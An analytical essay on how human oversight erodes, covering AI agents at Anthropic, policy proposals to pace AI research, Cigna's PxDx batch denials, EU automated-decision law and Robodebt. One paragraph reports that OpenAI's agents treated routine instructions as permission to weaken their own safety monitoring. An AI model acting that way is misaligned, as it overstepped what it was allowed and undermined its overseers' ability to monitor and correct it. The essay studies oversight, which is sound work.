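*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Without the waits, a 100-minute session would take about 20 minutes.

Keeping people involved means waiting for them, and the waiting takes up a larger share of each session as agents get faster. If the next model does the same work in 10 minutes and the person still takes 80, waiting makes up 89% of the session, and removing the person would make it nine times as fast. Gwern's argument about competition between companies also applies within a company, because a team that stops waiting gets ahead of one that waits. One employee told the researchers of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

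These numbers overstate the loss from agents waiting for employees. Some waits end with the employee giving the agent a new task, which automatic approval could not do. An employee may also be supervising several agents at once, so one agent's waiting time is not lost working time. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some requests also deserve no attention. An engineer complained that agents raise trivial and serious problems with equal urgency. Better sorting of requests would reduce waiting without reducing effective review.

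Employees also spend more of their effort managing agents. The share of this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The figure comes from a classifier that judged 2,000 one-line summaries of chats with Claude, though some accounts present it as a share of working time. Meta-work includes planning and reviewing for other agents, writing reusable instructions, and building dashboards to monitor agents. The category doesn't distinguish closer supervision from building tools that let people supervise less, so the rise could reflect either.

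Companies can also end up delegating more to AI agents than anyone decided to. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

### Fewer junior engineers

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share barely changed outside the technical departments. Managers began to discuss the change in January 2026, and by April engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need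 junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains that experienced people's intuition is more valuable because Claude can now run experiments that used to take a large team.

In the short run this probably improves review. In the 2025 interviews, a security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have, with a problem that only someone with experience would see.

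The difficulty comes later, because people gain that experience by doing junior work. Hochstein worries that if the software industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors, a concern similar to Bainbridge's about factory operators. The juniors who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues. In 2025, some of Anthropic's senior staff noticed that junior people asked them fewer questions because they asked Claude first.

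However, these figures are shares of staff at a company that was growing very fast, and Token Runner notes that technical hiring kept rising in absolute terms. If headcount tripled while the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56% and juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff, the number of junior technical employees still grew by about 80%. This is a rough estimate because the figures don't cover exactly the same periods, but it makes a fall in their number unlikely.

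Anthropic can also hire reviewers whom other companies trained. The industry as a whole can't, so the supply of reviewers depends on how many employers rely on others to train them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of the measures Anthropic has taken for its own staff, such as share ownership and moves to new roles, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

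Outside Anthropic, it is less certain how much of the hiring slump AI has caused. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, finds that job markets exposed to AI were getting worse before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He told the Guardian that companies may be reversing their pandemic hiring, or blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. A hiring slump reduces the supply of future reviewers whatever its cause, though one with ordinary causes is more likely to end.

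### Whether the agents' code is worse

If agents write code as well as people do, a fall in review coverage matters less. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote for a person with code that person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the program. They measured how much was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes and how often a change was explicitly reversed. They also looked for signs of hasty work, such as notes to fix something later. The two kinds of code showed no difference in rates of deletion and reversal.

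This careful comparison is the study's best evidence that wider delegation has not lowered quality. It rules out the simplest worry, that employees are adding large amounts of code that soon has to be removed. But if the rate of bad changes stays the same, more code still means more mistakes. If two changes in every hundred are bad, an engineer who used to make 100 changes and now makes 510 produces about ten bad ones instead of two.

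The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. In the 2025 interviews, engineers said they gave Claude work that was easy to verify or had low stakes, and kept conceptually hard problems for themselves. If they still do, agents should have a lower reversal rate than people, so an equal rate is less impressive. A more serious problem is that people can only reverse mistakes that someone has noticed. When review weakens, reviewers find fewer faults in both human and agent code, and reversal rates can stay low while hidden faults accumulate. Park's summary doesn't report a catch rate, the share of faults that reviewers find. Planting errors in code would show whether Anthropic's reviewers still find faults.

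Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays the Guardian's interviews with outside critics of the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the study reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to shift development to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Anthropic has published only aggregate figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

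Posada's suspicion applies more to some results than to others. A company that sells AI agents benefits from reporting high agent hours and output, but it benefits less from admitting that its engineers could read at most a tenth of what the agents write. Still, calling human attention a "bottleneck" makes the reviewer sound like an obstacle, and Anthropic sells the product that would remove that bottleneck.

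### Proposals to pace AI research

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 are meant to stop AI from taking over AI research too quickly. Most of them rely at least partly on rules that apply when a company takes a defined step, such as releasing a model. Companies may delegate work to AI slowly without taking any such step. A rule based on continuing measurement would instead apply when a quantity, such as the number of code changes per reviewer, crossed a limit.

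*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published in July. It drew 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and has since reached 1,171. The signers include Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace this research.

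The letter is a nonbinding request, and it does not specify what would trigger those tools. It refers to existing work on monitoring the release of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. But a company can hand more and more of its research to a model it released months ago. To catch that, monitoring would have to cover how companies use AI internally.

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states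 to build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait begins when training ends, so it doesn't restrict growing reliance on an existing model. Anthropic could go from six agent hours per employee hour to sixty without a new wait, as long as the agents ran on a model whose waiting period was already over. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, if no single improvement produced a model that counted as much stronger.

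The waiting period would still delay the increase in delegation that follows each new model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, so delegation grows partly in jumps. Postponing each jump would give the company time to test whether its reviewers can cope with the new model's work.

How much time the rule would gain is disputed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. The exact delay depends on the forecasting model, but it is short because the rule restricts only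 the newest AI model. The same gap lets companies gradually delegate more work to their other models.

Other critics want to go much further. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

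The embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan most likely to notice a slow handover of work to AI agents. They would have access similar to an employee's and would be present between model launches, so they could follow the same logs that Wilmers and colleagues used. They would still need a limit at which somebody has to act if coverage falls.

The plan is not law, but Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Parekh (2026) adds in the newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughably short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the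 level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock estimate that the gain would be only 37 days.

### Bills in Congress and the White House accord

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills on frontier AI proposed by members of the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Under the White House's voluntary approach, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September.

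| Measure | What sets it off | Would slow delegation set it off? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A finding that a model is dangerous | No, unless evaluators also study how the company uses the model | Not law; sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A plan to release an advanced model, which would need approval | No, if the company uses the model only internally or already has approval | Not law |
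| SAFE AI Act | Capabilities growing faster than a limit the government may set | Not by itself, but government evaluators inside the company could see it | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |
| White House accord | Fixed dates: auditors by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Only if the standards cover the quality of human review | Voluntary |

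The MONITOR Act is the least suited to this problem, because the delegation Wilmers and colleagues describe happens inside the company. Anthropic's researchers could rely on an unreleased model for months before anyone applied for approval.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties, in addition to placing evaluators in the companies. No particular step is needed to trigger liability, and it gives a company a reason to keep review effective as well as formally in place. But it works only after someone outside the company has been harmed and has traced the harm to the model, and an agent that weakens its own developer's monitoring might not harm any third party.

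Auditors under the accord will inspect companies whether or not anything has gone wrong, which makes the audits suited to detecting a gradual loss of oversight. Their findings will depend on the standards due in January. Auditors who only check that a named person approved every change would pass a company whose reviewers no longer read the changes. They would catch the problem if they planted errors or sampled the changes that a filter let through.

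The bills' prospects improved in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping regulation to serve itself at the public's expense (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company drafts rules for its own market. Anthropic can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor can, and a general slowdown could help today's leaders keep their positions. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the plan, so investors evidently did not expect it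 to hurt the company much.

In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture, and in November that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The design of the waiting period is a better defence against that accusation than the company's record, because it would bind only a company whose new model advances the frontier, so a smaller competitor could keep working while the leader waited. Many of the people who signed the July letter also work for Anthropic's rivals, which would gain nothing from rules that favoured Anthropic.

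The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for testing, audits and approvals, because their costs are harder for small companies to bear, unless the law exempts developers below the frontier. The complaint that the plan is too weak doesn't show whether the charge is true, because a company that wanted to capture its regulator would propose rules it could easily follow, but so might a company that wanted a first step its rivals would accept.

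## Insurance denials and credit scores: signatures without review

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. The insurer can cite the doctor's signature as evidence that it complied. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files. European courts have considered a similar problem with credit scores, in which a bank employee may sign a refusal that the score has already determined.

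### How PxDx turned down claims

Before the insurer refused a claim, staff normally entered it into the insurer's system, a nurse screened it, and a medical director (a doctor the insurer employs to judge claims) reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying the bill for a cheap test cost Cigna less.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on savings, came to Cigna around 2010 and changed this. His team listed tests and procedures, along with the illnesses for which each was acceptable. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". When a clinic sends in a claim after treating a patient, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, who rejects it along with many others by electronic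 signature. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that fifty claims took ten seconds.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, an insurer would lose money by doing one to save $135. The requirement that a doctor decide had therefore protected patients indirectly, by making small denials unprofitable. PxDx removed the cost of the doctor's review but kept the signature, and Cigna added the test.

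A former executive who helped conceive the system said the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. PxDx therefore resembles a defection more than erosion, because the process required little of the doctors' attention from the start. Unlike most defections, though, it was hard to see from outside, because the doctors stayed and kept signing. The public learned of the system more than ten years later, from internal records and former employees. Muney said his group had built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, a rival insurer. UnitedHealthcare did not directly address whether it uses such a system.

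### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to the documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor working 40 hours a week would have gotten through all the denials in two and a half weeks. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

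An average of 1.2 seconds leaves little time for even a few careful reviews. If the doctors had spent one minute each on 1% of the claims, that would have used 50 of the 100 hours and left about 0.6 seconds for each of the others. The work was also concentrated among a few doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which is nearly 3,000 per working day, and two others rejected more than 80,000 and 63,000 in two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

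The catch rate here is the share of wrongful denials that the doctor stops. Review coverage was complete on paper, since a doctor signed every denial. ProPublica's documents don't give a catch rate, but the process gave doctors almost no way to identify wrongful denials. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The reason for the test was in van Terheyden's medical record, but former employees say that medical directors using PxDx did not see patient records. A doctor with only the codes could have spent an hour on them and found only the mismatch that the software had already found.

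When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor had more information but still upheld the denial, because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer finally read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of every 300,000 denials would go unchallenged. Axios reported in *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Cigna that the high rate of successful appeals suggested patients were paying for care Cigna should have covered. That success rate is a reason for suspicion, but it can't be treated as the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

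### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and published a point-by-point reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It wrote that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It added that a clinic can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit, and that a patient who used an in-network provider should not receive a bill. Cigna also wrote that the savings go to clients such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

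Some of this is persuasive, because many mismatches are probably coding errors or tests that the patient didn't need, and ProPublica itself reported that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But the 94% figure is for approvals, which need no doctor. If 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx processed about five million claims in those two months. Even a small error rate among the denials would affect thousands of people.

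Cigna also says that PxDx is "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms or AI, and its answer to a lawsuit (2025) repeats that PxDx is not an "algorithm". PxDx is far simpler than the AI agents that write code at Anthropic, but this makes little difference to oversight. A doctor who signs whatever arrives adds no protection, whether it comes from a lookup table or a neural network. The simplicity does support one part of Cigna's case, because if the rule is public and mechanical, having a doctor check the same codes again wastes the doctor's time. But in that case Cigna could have told customers that software applies the rule. According to the people suing it, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would make the decision.

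### The lawsuit in California

Cigna members sued the company in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the system. The court found that the plan's plain wording rules this out, because a medical director who merely "pushes the button" leaves the decision to the algorithm. Under California's insurance rules, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request also allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

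At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Cigna disputes those claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, which Cigna regards as the plaintiffs' main claim.

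By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one named plaintiff that month, leaving two of the original six. Under the schedule both sides proposed, the remaining two had until 29 October to ask the judge to let them represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. Cigna's reply was due in January 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. Lawyers in a parallel case in Connecticut are sharing the witness interviews. More than three years after ProPublica's report, there has been no trial on how long Cigna's doctors looked at the claims.

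### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

California already allowed only licensed and competent health professionals to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1120, which deals specifically with software. Insurers' associations opposed a draft that gave clinicians the final say, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1120* (2024).

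*California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't exempt its system by calling it simple sorting. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent clinician must make that decision after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law also covers reviews done after treatment, as PxDx's are.

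A doctor who signs in a second would not satisfy this requirement, because nobody can consider a recommendation and a medical history in that time. Neither would a doctor who never opens the file. Thirty seconds would be harder to judge, because the law sets no minimum time and no minimum share of wrongful denials that doctors must catch. A doctor could open each file, glance at it and approve what the software proposed. The state regulator can inspect the software, examines compliance in its periodic surveys of each insurer and can impose penalties. To find empty reviews, it would also need to examine the doctors' work, for instance by checking logs of which files they opened or testing how many planted wrongful denials they stop.

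Other states have since passed their own versions. *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from RISE, a trade body for health plans, lists seven enacted in 2026 alone. *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), from the National Law Review, provides several of the details here. Arizona's rule is in the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), and the American Medical Association describes Texas's. The state laws differ in wording in ways that matter for a batch signature.

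| State | What the law requires | Would signing a batch unread comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, and a qualified reviewer must issue it | Arguably, since a qualified person issued it |
| California, Washington | The clinician must review the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No |
| Arizona | The medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment | No |
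| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | No, if selecting the claim for denial counts as partly making the decision |

Iowa's and Washington's rules concern prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval before treatment, so they largely wouldn't apply to a system like PxDx. Arizona's law has a separate section for claims that a provider has already submitted. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to administer the plan.

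Most of these laws regulate who decides and what they look at, but a few also require figures that could reveal a change in denials. Washington's insurers must report the percentage of their prior authorisation denials that were made with the help of AI. Maryland now requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions and lets its insurance commissioner investigate a significant increase. If Cigna had added the nerve test to its list under such a rule, 17,800 new denials a year might have attracted attention, even with a valid signature on each. Careless denials would not attract attention under the rule if their number stayed steady.

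### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

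Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it cheaply by hiring someone to sign the decisions. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Under guidelines they adopted in final form in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the claimant still has to find out what happened between the software's output and the signature.

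The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found a way around part of this difficulty in *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a debt. After a bank refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued.

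The court's reasoning runs in four steps:

1. Article 22 applies to a "decision", and the word is broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA's software produced the score without a person, so the processing was solely automated.
3. The German court had found that a poor score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affects the applicant about as much as the refusal does.
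4. A score on which the lender "draws strongly" is thus itself an automated decision, even though someone at the bank acts on it afterwards.

The ruling moves the decision to an earlier point. The bank employee may have signed the letter, but the court looked behind the signature to the step that had fixed the outcome. Otherwise, as a passage that Law360 quotes in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* puts it, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22". SCHUFA could have declined to explain the score because it didn't make the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies without the person having to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

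### What a claimant has to prove

The third step was a factual finding that the CJEU took from the German court. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. Another claimant would have to prove the same fact about another lender.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, and an employee signs every decision. SCHUFA gives 200 applicants a low score, and the employee refuses 196 of them, or 98%. The employee also refuses 80 of the other 800, or 10%. These invented figures would be good evidence under the ruling, because a low score almost always leads to a refusal. They don't quite prove that the employee ignores the files. If the score is accurate, an employee who read every application carefully might refuse the same 196 people.

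An experiment could show whether the score or the employees' own judgment determined the refusals. The bank would give its employees copies of the same 200 files with the low scores replaced by high ones. If they now refused only 25, the score had determined the refusals, but if they still refused 180, they had been judging the applicants on other grounds. The CJEU did not require such a test, and a refused applicant cannot run one. The applicant has only one letter and needs the bank's records for everyone else to learn how often its staff depart from the score, how long they take, what they see on the screen and whether a manager has to approve an exception.

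In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. But this right applies only to automated decisions, and the claimant may still be trying to prove that the decision was automated.

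The American lawsuit shows how hard even the first step can be. Three of the six named plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that it had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that PxDx denials come with a particular kind of letter, which the three had never received. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they had no evidence. Another plaintiff's letter mentioned PxDx, but he learned what that meant from ProPublica.

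The CJEU did not define how "strongly" a lender must rely on a credit score for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores falls under it, but one that refuses 80% might not. A bank could exploit this by approving some low-scoring applicants without reading their files any more carefully. The court also has not settled how its reasoning applies when one company, like Cigna, runs the software and employs the person who signs. A court would then have to decide directly whether that person's involvement was real.

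### Article 14 of the AI Act and the British test

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

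Article 14 requires more than a signature, and it places duties on developers, who can change the interface, which a tired employee cannot do. But almost all of it concerns what the overseer is able to do, and a bank employee can have a working override button and never press it. Knowing about automation bias doesn't cure it either. Article 14 doesn't require a measured catch rate, though a regulator could reasonably ask for one as evidence that oversight is effective.

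The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals. For health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer that used AI to refuse claims might fall outside it. A European system like PxDx might not count as AI, because the Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. California's broader wording avoids both gaps.

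The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and by March 2026 the member states and the European Parliament had adopted positions on extending the deadlines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Negotiators provisionally agreed on fixed dates in May, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June. The member states had promised to approve the text if Parliament did, Digital Watch reported in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The new timetable moves Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, European borrowers depend mainly on Article 22. The Commission had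 also proposed weakening that article, but the member states dropped the idea in a draft compromise, according to the digital rights group EDRi in *The Digital Omnibus*.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rule on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This definition resolves the ambiguity in "solely", and a doctor or loan officer who signs unread batches would very probably not count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

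But a British company that fails the test now faces fewer restrictions. The same Act lifted the general prohibition on solely automated decisions and kept tight limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most others, the company must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender whose staff sign off on decisions without reviewing them could therefore admit that its software decides and offer these safeguards. That would at least be honest, and lenders would have less reason to employ people just to sign.

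### Green's case against oversight laws

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks better wording will not fix such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

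Besides automation bias, Green cites evidence that people override algorithms in the wrong cases, so giving them more discretion can make decisions worse or less fair. In experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, participants used a risk score to help predict outcomes such as whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They could not reliably judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and did not adjust their reliance on the score to its performance. Explaining an algorithm's output doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

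The second half of the argument is that when oversight fails, these laws lend legitimacy to a flawed system without correcting it. Requiring human review reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake. PxDx is a private system, but it fits this description well. The letter van Terheyden received carried a doctor's name, which made a code mismatch look like a medical judgment.

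Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify in writing using one for the decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the person harmed to the institution. If an insurance regulator had applied this process to PxDx, Cigna would have had to test whether its medical directors stop wrongful denials when they see only codes. California already has part of such a process. Insurers must file their review procedures with the regulator for approval and disclose them to the public on request, but they don't have to show that their reviewers catch wrongful denials.

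A good reply to Green accepts his evidence but points out that most of it describes people working under ordinary conditions, which can change. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had first committed to a correct answer nearly always kept it when they judged that the AI's citations didn't support its wrong answer. A law could require reviewers to decide with the patient's file open, before seeing the software's recommendation. Green would not object to oversight that has passed a test, so the disagreement is mainly about how often oversight will pass and whether a legislature should require human review before anyone has shown that it works.

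Human reviewers can also do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes several roles for a person, including taking responsibility, treating the people affected with dignity and slowing a process down. A reviewer who catches few of the errors may still be worth having for one of these reasons. Van Terheyden got his money back because he could insist that someone outside Cigna read his record. Such reviews focus attention on cases where a person has a reason to complain, but they do nothing for the 95% who were expected not to appeal.

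But PxDx also shows the limits of this defence. The signatures added no delay, and the doctors who signed could not explain decisions about patients whose records they had not seen. For a law to make a person answerable for a decision, that person needs to know something about it.

Green's alternative also depends on people. Members of the public may have little time to read technical documents, and officials who approve many algorithms may come to approve them as routinely as Cigna's doctors approved denials. His review would take place before an agency starts using an algorithm, which is the right time to stop a system like PxDx, whose doctors had almost nothing to review from the start. Unless the agency has to repeat the test, however, the process would miss a reviewer who passes in the first year but has stopped reading by the third.

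## Robodebt: a government removes human checks in one step

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019, using a calculation it later admitted was unlawful. Cigna had at least kept its doctors' signatures, but Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, stopped its officers from gathering the evidence that showed whether someone owed money, and then had a computer issue most of the debts. Identifiable people made this decision on a known date, so Robodebt is a fairly clear case of defection.

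The system divided a person's income by a number of fortnights, compared the result with what the person had declared, and applied fixed rules to the difference. It used no machine learning, but it shows the effect of removing review, perhaps better than a newer system would. When an organisation replaces its staff with an AI model, the quality of the decisions and the amount of review change together. Centrelink's officers had worked from the same tax data, matched in the same way, so the new system mainly removed the work they had done with it.

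### What officers did by hand

Centrelink pays benefits fortnightly, and recipients declare what they earned each fortnight. From 2004 the agency compared these declarations with the income that employers had reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017) describes the procedure in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report he wrote as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government departments. The comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Centrelink ranked them by risk, and its officers investigated the top 20,000 or so.

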